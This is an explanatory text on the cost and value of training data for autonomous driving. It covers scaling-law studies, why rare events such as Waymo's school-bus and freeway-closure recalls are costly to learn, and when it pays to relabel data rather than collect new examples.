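### How to divide a computing budget

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, about 55 times as much as NVIDIA's largest set. Its models receive a description of the scene from other software instead of processing camera images. The description includes the road layout, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users over the past five seconds. From this, the models predict how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. Each model builds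 a path by choosing one small movement after another from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word. Its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the movement that actually followed.

The researchers wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. A larger model needs more computation for each example, so it can process fewer examples on the same budget. They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million adjustable numbers, on seven computation budgets. On each budget, the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest had processed too few examples, so a mid-sized model did best.

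The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to C^0.44, where C is the amount of computation. With ten times the computation, the best choice is a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Doubling the examples works best with a model 2.7 times as large, and the two changes together take nearly five times the computation. A company that buys more data but keeps its old model will gain less than if it also enlarged the model, which is consistent with what happened when NVIDIA's researchers switched to a larger network.

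For the same amount of computation, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of driving data to learn less common behaviour. Small models have an advantage in a car, where they must respond quickly on limited hardware.

Waymo's loss also levelled off towards a floor, and the researchers could not tell why. People's movements may be partly unpredictable, in which case no amount of spending would help. But the cause could also be something a company could fix, either the simplified description of the scene or training examples that overlap because a new one begins every 1.5 seconds of the same recording.

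Extra computation can also improve a model without new recordings. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that, for models that generate driving video, training for longer lowered the error much faster than increasing the model's size. When computation was limited, longer training was the best way to improve a given model, though larger models eventually reached a lower error. These results concern the quality of generated video, so they are only indirect evidence about driving.

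Some data cost almost nothing extra, because a recording car also captures the movements of other road users around it. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on those movements, then tested how well the models predicted the path of the Waymo car that made the recording. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles driven by Waymo. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors, though, so recordings from other companies' cars could be less useful.

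### Predicting a path and driving a car

A low prediction error does not guarantee good driving. Researchers measure prediction with open-loop tests, which compare the model's path with the recorded one. The model never controls the car, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so each decision changes the situation it faces next.

Naumann and colleagues tested their networks in a simulator on two stretches of motorway with little traffic and measured how far the car went before it left the road. The distance increased as training data grew to 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometre, or 36 seconds of driving at 100 kilometres an hour, even though the prediction error fell by about 16 percent on the fitted curve between 256 and 8,192 hours. Altering the training pictures to look more like the simulator did not help, and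 neither did enlarging the part of the network that plans the path.

Part of the reason, according to Naumann and colleagues, is covariate shift, a difference between the situations a system meets in use and those in its training data. A car that imitates good drivers will sooner or later drift slightly off centre. Good drivers are seldom in that position, so the model has few examples of how to steer back. Its next prediction is worse, the car drifts farther, and the errors build up. Another thousand hours of good driving adds very few examples of recovery. The researchers suggest adding examples that begin near the edge of the lane and in which the car returns to the centre, or training the model while it drives in simulation.

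Waymo's results were more encouraging. Baniodeh and colleagues gave their models a route to follow and ran them through simulated scenarios of 30 seconds each. The number of failed scenarios kept falling as the computation used in training grew. They suggest that earlier researchers found a weak link between prediction and driving because they compared models with different designs, whereas Waymo changed only the scale. That cannot explain NVIDIA's plateau, because NVIDIA's researchers also kept the design fixed while they added data. The two projects differ in several other ways:

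| | Naumann and colleagues (NVIDIA) | Baniodeh and colleagues (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| What increased | Hours of data | Computation, with model size and data growing together |
| Input | One camera picture, with no history | Road users, road layout and traffic lights, with five seconds of history |
| Output | One path | 128 possible paths, from which the software picks one |
| Simulated test | Two quiet motorway scenarios | A varied set of 30-second scenarios |
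| Failure | Leaving the road | Causing a collision, or getting much farther or less far than the human driver did |

The two measures of failure are hard to compare. A Waymo model fails a scenario if it drives much more slowly than the human did, even if it drives safely, so failures can decrease without any reduction in collisions. A 30-second scenario also gives small steering errors less time to build up. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a scaling law for driving performance, as opposed to loss.

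The inputs may also matter. NVIDIA's network was trained on real images and then given simulated ones, while Waymo's models received the same kind of scene description in training and in simulation.

### One path or many

When several paths are reasonable, a network that produces only one tends to average them. If half the drivers in the training data pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average error goes straight into it. A generative planner, such as a diffusion model, learns the range of likely paths and samples one, so its path can pass on the left or the right.

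*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compared single-path and diffusion planners within the same driving system. The researchers, from Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, trained each planner on five sets of simulated driving, each about twice the size of the one before, then tested it on 220 short simulated routes. With little data, the single-path planner did slightly better. Its gains slowed after about 8,000 training scenes, while the diffusion planner kept improving by about the same amount with each doubling, up to the largest set. With the extra data, the share of routes the diffusion system completed successfully rose from 55 to 73 percent.

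This is the most direct evidence that a plateau can come from the planner's design rather than the data. The design probably explains only part of NVIDIA's plateau, though, because a car keeping its lane on a quiet motorway seldom has to choose between two manoeuvres. Holtz and colleagues also taught both planners to recover from drifting by shifting and rotating the car's position in the training data. Their demonstrations came from a rule-based program driving in the simulator, so the diffusion planner may not keep improving in the same way on recordings of human drivers.

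When the same researchers compressed the scene information before it reached the planner, the share of successful routes rose from 36 to 57 percent, while the average path error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. The two versions would therefore have scored almost the same in an open-loop test. The researchers think the uncompressed system had learned to rely on irrelevant landmarks.

Results from a simpler imitation model suggest that clean inputs alone do not prevent a plateau. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the model received positions instead of pictures, as Waymo's did, but its driving in simulation levelled off after about 20,000 nine-second scenes, or only 50 hours of driving. The researchers also trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which it drives in simulation and is rewarded for good results. With at most 10,000 scenes,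 it had far fewer collisions than the imitation model and left the road much less often. It experiences the consequences of its own mistakes in training, so the result fits the covariate-shift explanation. However, the simulator left out scenes with traffic lights and overpasses, so the test was easier than city driving.

Models with good closed-loop scores can also have weaknesses that the scores don't show. Jeon and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the models' predictions of where nearby cars would go from the numbers inside the networks. Before near-collisions, the models often failed to predict in time where the other car was going. When the researchers removed other cars from the simulation, which should have made driving easier, the models drove worse. Training on more data had improved the models' scores, but they had not learned to identify in time which cars mattered.

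### Which data to buy

In the curves so far, every hour of driving counts as equally useful. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, fitted a separate curve to each source of data. They evaluated their model with a driving score that has replaced path error as the standard measure for planners. The score combines penalties for faults, such as causing a collision or leaving the road, with points for progress and comfort.

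The researchers had ten-second clips from four cities. Clips from Boston and Singapore improved the score fastest at first. Gains from the Pittsburgh clips were steadier and eventually overtook the others, while the Las Vegas clips added the least and their gains levelled off early. The researchers' method adds one clip at a time, always from the city whose learning curve predicts the largest next gain. Within each city, it ranks the clips by how the current model scores on them.

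With 1,000 clips chosen this way, the model scored 81.7 out of 100, compared with 80.4 for 4,000 clips chosen at random. The reduction in data was smaller in a collection that already concentrated on difficult driving, where 2,400 chosen clips (42 percent fewer) matched the result from all 4,141. The method needs some trial training runs for each source, and it assumes that clips from one city do not change the value of clips from another.

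Dimlioglu and colleagues chose from existing clips, so their percentages measure savings in training data, not in recording costs. To save on recording too, a company would have to fit the curves early, from a few hundred clips per city, and then send its cars where another hour of driving is likely to help most. For the model in this experiment, that would have meant fewer hours in Las Vegas and more in Pittsburgh.

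## Why do rare dangerous situations cost the most to learn?

Sending cars to a particular city helps to record situations that are common there, but some dangers are rare everywhere, such as a child running out from behind a parked lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. To record one of these, a company has to collect, store and search a great deal of data from uneventful driving, so each example costs far more than an ordinary one. Ordinary training then gives these expensive examples very little weight.

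### How averaging favours common cases

Training lowers the average loss, and mistakes on rare cases add little to that average. Suppose a pedestrian detector is wrong on 2 percent of ordinary pictures and 60 percent of pictures of wheelchair users, which make up one picture in a thousand. Cutting the error on ordinary pictures from 2 to 1.9 percent lowers the overall error by 0.1 percentage points. Halving the error on wheelchair users, from 60 to 30 percent, lowers it by only 0.03 percentage points. If the network has the capacity for only one of these improvements, training will favour the tiny gain on ordinary pictures.

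The National Academies committee warns that errors increase when cases that were rare in training become more common in use. If the same detector operated outside a rehabilitation hospital, where wheelchair users appeared in one in ten pictures, its overall error would rise from about 2 percent to 8 percent with no change in the software.

Engineers can give rare examples more weight in training. If they counted each picture of a wheelchair user ten times, halving the error on those pictures would be worth three times as much as the small gain on ordinary ones. This needs no new data, but it adds no variety, so a large network can memorise the 50 wheelchair pictures it has and still fail on new ones.

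Extra weight also makes the model overestimate how likely a danger is. Suppose a danger occurs in one scene in 10,000 on the road, and engineers raise its share of the training data to one in ten. That multiplies the odds of the danger in the data by about 1,100. When the trained model gives a scene a 50 percent chance of containing the danger, the real chance is only about 0.09 percent, and a car that braked for every such scene would nearly always brake unnecessarily. Engineers can correct this by dividing the model's odds by 1,100, but first they need to know how often the danger occurs on the road, which is hard to measure because it is rare.

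### How many miles a thousand examples take

Suppose a company drives until it has recorded 1,000 examples of an event. If the event happens once per 100,000 miles, the company needs to drive 100 million miles. If it happens once per 10 million miles, the company needs to drive 10 billion.

Few companies drive that far. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, reported that Waymo's system had passed 100 million total miles that July and was adding about 2 million a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The table uses that weekly figure, an assumed average speed of 25 miles an hour, and the illustrative $50 per hour of recording from the previous section.

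| | Event once per 100,000 miles | Event once per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Miles for 1,000 examples | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Time at 2 million miles a week | 50 weeks | 96 years |
| Recording cost | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Cost per example | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Examples expected in Waymo's 447,000 hours of research data | about 110 | about 1 |
| Examples expected in NVIDIA's 8,192 hours | about 2 | almost certainly none |

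An ordinary driving image cost about $5 in the startup example. A robotaxi company pays much less than the table suggests, because its passengers' fares cover most of the cost of driving. Fares don't shorten the 96 years, but a larger fleet would.

Even a thousand examples may not be enough. NVIDIA's prediction error fell as the hours of driving increased. If the error on a rare event falls in the same way with the number of examples of that event, halving the part that more data can remove takes 5.7 times as many examples. For the rarer event in the table, that means another 47 billion miles of driving.

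Most events also come in several versions. A car can meet a stopped school bus from behind, from a side street or from the far side of a four-lane road, in daylight or at dusk. If an event has ten equally common versions and the company wants 1,000 examples of each, it has to drive ten times as far as it would for 1,000 examples in total.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm, a small hinged stop sign, while children get on or off. Other drivers must wait until the signals stop. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

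According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), Atlanta's schools had reported six such incidents since May. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had fixed the software and whether it would keep its cars off the road at the times the district had requested.

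Waymo's engineers found a software fault in October, and the company sent an update to its cars between 5 and 17 November. It announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 5 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall was a formal report of a defect and did not require taking any car to a garage.

On 5 November Waymo told the Austin district that the updates were in place. The district's lawyer replied on 20 November that there had been five more violations since, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, because the update didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, saying it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human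 drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

In early December Waymo and the district spent four hours testing in a district parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers and ran them as Waymo's staff asked. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January Austin had counted 24 in all. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, the NTSB, describes one on 12 January in which the car stopped and then drove on after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's total had reached nine.

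In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the earlier fix had worked. Most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first event the company traced to the fault, and that event led to no citation. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

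### Was a shortage of data to blame?

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to report defects. Its software already had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other vehicles that have priority. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions sometimes led it to calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car moved off. The November update made the software prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way.

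If that is the whole explanation, more pictures of school buses would have helped little. The cars were already slowing or stopping for the buses, and the mistake came afterwards, when two sensible rules conflicted. Those rules seldom conflict in ordinary driving, so average performance could look fine while performance in these rare cases got worse. Better testing before the August release might have caught the problem more cheaply than new training data could have fixed it.

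But the explanation probably does not cover every case. Atlanta's count goes back to May, which suggests that at least one incident happened before the August release, and many others happened after the fix. Hafezizadeh also told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all before passing a bus, which does not seem to fit an explanation in which the car waits and then moves to avoid being in the way.

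A shortage of data could explain some of these cases. A model with few examples of bus lights seen from across a wide road, or in low sun, may misread them. The parking-lot session is consistent with that explanation, but equally consistent with Waymo only wanting to test its new software. Neither Waymo nor the federal investigators have published how many stopped buses the training data contained, or how performance changed as Waymo added more. The NTSB had not determined a cause as of its March account.

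School buses are common. The Austin district alone has 519 with cameras, which record a little over 7,000 illegal passes by all drivers each year. A fleet that works on school mornings should encounter stopped buses regularly. If Waymo was short of data, the gap was more likely in particular combinations of road layout, light and traffic than in buses generally. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the September incident an "edge case". The term may fit the way the car approached the bus, but it is an odd description of something as routine as a bus letting children off.

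### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Dmitri Dolgov, one of its co-chief executives, told reporters that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Most freeway miles are uneventful, so a system can do well on nearly all of them and still have little experience of rare situations, such as a lane that roadworkers have just closed.

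In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures to deal with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. More training examples might help with recognition. The priority problem resembles the one with the school buses, where one rule for safe or considerate driving overrode another in a rare situation. Waymo's update addressed both problems and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction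 zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The fix did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the recall documents, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The last three happened after Waymo released a further update on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). In those three, cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

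Eleven incidents in 40 days are a serious problem for the people working on the road, but they give engineers very little to learn from. If the fleet was still covering 2 million miles a week, there was about one incident per million miles. The fleet has grown since NHTSA published that mileage figure, so incidents were probably even rarer per mile overall, though more frequent per mile of freeway.

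On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. According to Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, it cited three cars that had entered a construction closure near Burlingame on 5 November and one that had tried the next day to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended its freeway service in other states too. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, although the software fix was still unfinished.

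### Driving in fewer places

When a company's cars cannot yet handle a rare case, the company can shrink their operating domain so that they no longer encounter it, which is much faster than collecting data. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall in May.

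The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerned hand signals. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one of its cars was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had completed a software update for the problem on 6 November. It could not easily have avoided the problem by restricting the domain, because police can start directing traffic at almost any junction.

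| Recall | Situation | Vehicles | Waymo's first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads with higher speed limits | 3,791 | Smaller operating domain |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Software update, then no freeway driving |
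| November 2026 | Hand signals at junctions | 4,488 | Software update |

Limiting where robotaxis can drive reduces revenue. Before Waymo used freeways, riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained that its cars took longer to cross the city than ordinary taxis, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeways in California could change the available routes, the length of rides and the price compared with Uber or Lyft. Waymo also expanded service to San Jose and its airport when it launched freeway rides, and airport trips are much less attractive on slow roads.

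Whether a company should accept that loss or pay for data depends on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that freeway trips earn $30 of profit per car per day and that $20 million of data would make the cars safe in closed lanes. A company with 4,488 cars would lose about $135,000 a day, or $4 million a month, by staying off freeways, so after five months the restriction would cost more than the data. A company with ten cars would lose only $300 a day and might sensibly stay off freeways for good.

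A ban on all freeways is easy to enforce because the map shows where they are, but it gives up thousands of safe miles for every dangerous one. A ban on construction zones alone would preserve nearly all the revenue, but the car would have to recognise a construction zone to stay out of it. The National Academies committee points out that a system that uses machine learning to detect the edge of the domain makes errors of its own. Waymo could learn of planned closures in advance, but it would still need its cameras to find a lane closed after a crash.

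Austin asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during set hours on school days, a limit that would have been easy to enforce because it depended only on the time. The hours came to just over eight a day and included both rush hours, and Waymo refused. The company gave up freeways more readily, although in November it had little choice in California.

Restricting where the cars drive also cuts off cheap data, because cars that stay off freeways record no closed freeway lanes. Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo must pay those specialists and collects no fares on the test drives, so each example of a closed lane costs more when the company most needs it.

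### Going where the rare event is

A company can avoid much of the cost of random driving if it knows where an event will happen. Suppose road authorities in one region publish their planned closures, and ten cars with safety drivers each visit five of them a night. They would collect 1,000 examples in 20 nights. With eight-hour shifts at $50 an hour per car, this would cost $80,000, or $80 an example. An example of an event that turns up once per 100,000 miles of random driving costs 2,500 times as much.

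To capture events that follow no schedule, a company can program its cars to save a recording when something unusual happens, such as hard braking or an unfamiliar object. The company then has less footage to search, but its cars must drive just as far. In 100 million miles at 25 miles an hour, a fleet records 4 million hours, or 1.44 billion ten-second clips. Suppose 1,000 of them show the event, and a detector catches 800 while wrongly flagging one clip in 10,000. Someone then has to review about 145,000 clips. At 20 seconds each, that takes about 800 hours, or five months' work for one person. If the event happens only once per 10 million miles, the same amount of review yields only eight examples.

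The 200 clips that the detector misses are unlikely to be a random sample. The National Academies committee explains that networks learn only the features they need for the training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in a feature the network never had to learn, the network will not recognize it as new. The detector may therefore miss the recordings the company needs most. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided a check independent of Waymo's software.

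Choosing data carefully can also make a smaller set more useful. Dimlioglu and colleagues got a better driving score from 1,000 chosen clips than from 4,000 random ones. But their score covered all kinds of driving, and there may be almost no examples of a very rare event to choose from.

Companies can also stage an event, as Waymo and the Austin district did with their seven buses. If each bus had switched its lights on every two minutes for four hours, the session would have produced 840 activations, all from one parking lot on one day, with no children crossing and no impatient drivers. On the street on 12 January, four other cars passed the stopped bus while the Waymo car was waiting. Using buses from several manufacturers helps a model recognise different lights, but it doesn't teach the model about cars passing a stopped bus.

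### Simulating the rare event

When an event is too dangerous to stage, engineers can rebuild a recorded incident in a simulator and vary it by moving the cones, dimming the light or adding a lorry that blocks the view. Ten real incidents with 100 variations each give 1,000 examples. The labels cost almost nothing, because the simulator already has the position of every object. In the simulator, a car can also practise recovering from its own mistakes, as Jeon and colleagues' reinforcement-learning model did.

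The main risk is a mismatch between simulated training data and the real world, which the National Academies committee calls sim-to-real shift. Engineers can simulate only the variations they think of. If every simulated closure has a neat, unbroken line of cones, a model never trains on a line with a gap wide enough to drive through. Simulated pictures can also differ from camera images in details that people barely notice but a network relies on.

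Simulation may be better suited to conflicts between rules, such as the one Waymo described in its school-bus recall. Photographic realism matters less in these cases, because the question is whether the car stays stopped once the software has recognised the bus. Engineers could test every new release at thousands of simulated bus stops before it reaches a public road, and the tests would cost little more than the computation.

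A company still needs real examples to check whether the simulated ones have worked. If an event happens once per 10 million miles, collecting just 50 examples for this check through random driving would take 500 million miles, or nearly five years at Waymo's 2025 rate.

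## Is it better to buy more labels or more reliable ones?

A company can pay for a second opinion on an existing label or for a new example. The better choice depends on how often the labellers are wrong, how much a new example costs, and whether the labellers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose annotators mislabel one picture in ten at random, sometimes missing a pedestrian and sometimes marking one who isn't there. Among similar pictures, right labels still outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a model that fits the whole group learns the right answer. In every 100 labels, the ten wrong ones cancel ten right ones, leaving a net 80. Random scatter grows with the square root of the number of labels, so about 1.6 times as many examples (1/0.8²) make up for the errors. If the annotators are right only 60 percent of the time, the net is 20 and it takes 25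 times as many examples. This is a rough rule, and a network that memorises individual wrong labels will do worse.

Now suppose the annotators' only mistake is that they never mark people on electric scooters as pedestrians. If scooter riders are one pedestrian in 100, the labels are 99 percent accurate, compared with 90 percent for the tired annotators. But the model learns to ignore scooter riders, and another million pictures with the same mistake will not help. The 99 percent labels could easily be the worse purchase for safety.

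### What a majority vote adds

If three people label the same example and the majority decides, the result is right when all three are right or when exactly two are. If each is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a right answer is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three labels are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the majority is correct with probability 0.729 + 0.243, or 97.2 percent. The error rate falls from 10 percent to 2.8 percent for three times the labelling price. If each label has only a 60 percent chance of being correct, the majority vote raises accuracy to just 64.8 percent. The same calculation works for larger groups.

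| Accuracy of each labeller | Three votes | Five votes | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |

A company can get the same result as a three-person majority vote for less money by asking the third person only when the first two disagree, because a third vote cannot overturn two that match. Two labellers who are each right 90 percent of the time disagree on 18 percent of examples, so the average number of labels per example falls from 3 to 2.18.

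Adding weak labellers to a strong one can make things worse. If one labeller is right 90 percent of the time and two others 60 percent, their majority is right only 79.2 percent of the time, so the company would do better to pay only the first. Labellers' skill varies a good deal when the judgement is difficult. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five people whether a driving system's planned path added any danger compared with an expert's path. The three project researchers agreed in 79 percent of scenes. The other two were less consistent because they found it hard to work out the car's motion from a path drawn on a picture.

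The figures in the table are also correct only if the labellers make their mistakes independently. Suppose each labeller is 90 percent accurate, and half of their mistakes have a cause that affects everyone, such as a blurred picture or a badly written instruction. All the labellers are then wrong on the same 5 percent of examples. Three votes give 94.2 percent accuracy instead of 97.2, and adding more votes can't raise it above 95.

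*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* measured one such shared cause, the suggestion of an answer. Its annotators saw a suggested class for each object and either confirmed it or chose another. The researchers then had 11 people label a sample of the objects without a suggestion. Showing the suggestion had raised the suggested class's share of the vote by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and by 7 points in Pascal VOC, another everyday collection. There was no such bias in the street pictures of KITTI. A statistical correction removed more than half of the bias in the two everyday collections. Leaving out the suggestion avoids the bias but roughly doubled the time per answer.

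### One more label or one more example

In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) asked whether it is better to get another label for an example that already has one or to label a new example, and knew of no earlier systematic study of the question. They took 12 existing data sets, hid the true labels and simulated labellers who were right with a fixed probability. They then trained decision trees, a simple kind of model, on the simulated labels.

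In the first experiments, unlabelled examples were treated as free, which should favour buying new ones. With 100 examples of mushrooms and labellers who were right 60 percent of the time, extra labels for the same 100 still improved the model more than new examples did. With 50 examples and labellers who were right 80 percent of the time, new examples helped more, because 50 mushrooms were too few to learn from even with perfect labels. Relabelling is therefore better when the labels are poor and there are already enough examples for the learning curve to flatten. Otherwise, new examples are better.

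Relabelling becomes more attractive when the examples themselves cost money. In another test, an unlabelled example cost as much as three labels. An example with one label therefore cost as much as four labels, and an example with five labels cost as much as eight, so collecting five labels per example halved the number of examples the budget could buy. With labellers who were right 60 percent of the time, five labels per example still gave better models than one on 11 of the 12 data sets and tied on the other.

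Under the rough rule about net labels, an example whose final label is right with probability q is worth (2q − 1)² as much as a perfectly labelled one. For labellers who are right 90 percent of the time, taking three votes instead of one raises this value from 0.64 to 0.89, a gain of 39 percent. The extra labels are worth buying if an unlabelled example costs more than about four labels. For labellers who are right 60 percent of the time, they are worth buying if it costs more than about 0.7 labels. The rule undervalues relabelling in some cases, since relabelling did better in the mushroom test even when new examples were free.

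For the stroke software described earlier, fetching and cleaning a scan costs less than a quarter as much as having a radiologist label it, so it is usually better to add and label a new scan than to have the same one labelled again. A driving image costs roughly 5 to 24 times as much to record as to outline, which favours having a second and third person outline it. For a rare event that takes $200,000 of driving to record, even a dozen labels cost almost nothing by comparison, so it makes little sense for a company to rely on one.

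A company can choose which examples to relabel. The best method Sheng and colleagues found combined two measures of doubt, one based on the number and split of the votes and the other on how uncertain the predictions of a set of trained models were. When labellers were right 60 percent of the time, models trained this way averaged 79.5 percent accuracy, compared with 73.7 percent when the extra labels were spread evenly. Buying more labels wherever the votes were most evenly split wasted money, because the labels kept going to a small group of examples and never to those on which the first few labellers had all made the same mistake.

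All these results come from simulated labellers with independent errors and equal skill. The researchers expected real labellers to share mistakes, so the gains in practice are probably smaller.

### How errors enter driving labels

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. The companies included a car maker, its software suppliers and a firm that labels data. The researchers sorted the experts' accounts into 18 types of annotation error.

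| Group | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Completeness (6) | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; gaps in privacy compliance; missing edge cases; unbalanced selection of data; badly synchronised sensors |
| Accuracy (5) | Wrong class; badly drawn boxes; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias from people or labelling tools |
| Consistency (7) | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators not knowing the purpose; poor hand-offs; little review or logging; no common standards; labels that don't match across sensors |

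Many of the 18 items on the list are causes of wrong labels rather than wrong labels themselves. The list also leaves out anything the experts mentioned three times or fewer. It is a good guide to what worries people in the industry, but it doesn't give the error rate in any data set.

The interviews show how a systematic error arises. A car maker writes down its labelling requirements and sends them to a supplier, which passes them to an annotation firm. One researcher said the requirements were incomplete or altered by the time they reached the annotators. Another expert described a list of object types written in the United States that had no entry for trams. Annotators sometimes had to guess which pedestrians were "relevant", and one interviewee was unsure whether a person on a scooter counted. Instructions can also be too long to follow, and an annotation expert complained of 140-page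 guidelines.

Voting does little about errors like these. Three annotators with the same list will all fail to label the tram correctly, and the company will have paid three times for the same mistake. Adding trams to the list costs the same whether the data set has a thousand pictures or a million, so the company should usually improve the instructions before paying for extra votes. It has to hear from the annotators to know what to improve. The lack of a feedback loop was one of the two completeness problems the experts raised most often. One expert said that mistakes recurred because teams could not adjust their approach during the work.

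Reviewing labels by hand would catch some errors, but one expert called it uneconomic for the volume of data involved. Another said annotation companies had asked for 95 percent accuracy while relying entirely on manual checks. As the scooter example shows, a 95 percent target gives little protection if the errors are concentrated in labels for one kind of road user.

### Objects that nobody labelled

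The most common labelling error in driving pictures is a missing label. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* relabelled KITTI and much of Cityscapes, two collections of street pictures that engineers use to compare detectors. The number of labelled objects in KITTI rose by 60 percent, from 39,597 to 63,348, and the number of labelled pedestrians rose by nearly two-thirds. Cityscapes gained only 5 percent more labels, because its original labels were much more complete.

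The KITTI figure includes objects that the original annotators left unlabelled on purpose because they were in "don't care" regions, usually crowded or distant parts of a scene. The new annotators labelled everything. Of the 22,710 objects that had no box in the original, 6,650 were outside those regions, and only 545 of these were at least 40 pixels tall. A missing label for a large, nearby pedestrian is therefore fairly rare. Small objects still matter because a car travelling fast has to detect people while they are far away.

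In the relabelling, three annotators in turn marked every object they could find with a dot, two more drew or corrected a box around each one, and at least 11 voted on its class. An object that the first three annotators all missed never reached a vote. Experts who later checked a sample of KITTI pictures found that the original labels had missed 41.5 percent of visible objects and the new ones still missed 11.6 percent.

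Experts judged about 3 percent of the original class labels in KITTI to be clearly wrong, and the rate was about the same after 11 votes. The votes also recorded how uncertain people were about each object. But a company that only wants fewer errors in this kind of data should probably spend its money on searching again for missing objects instead of collecting more votes on the classes of objects already labeled.

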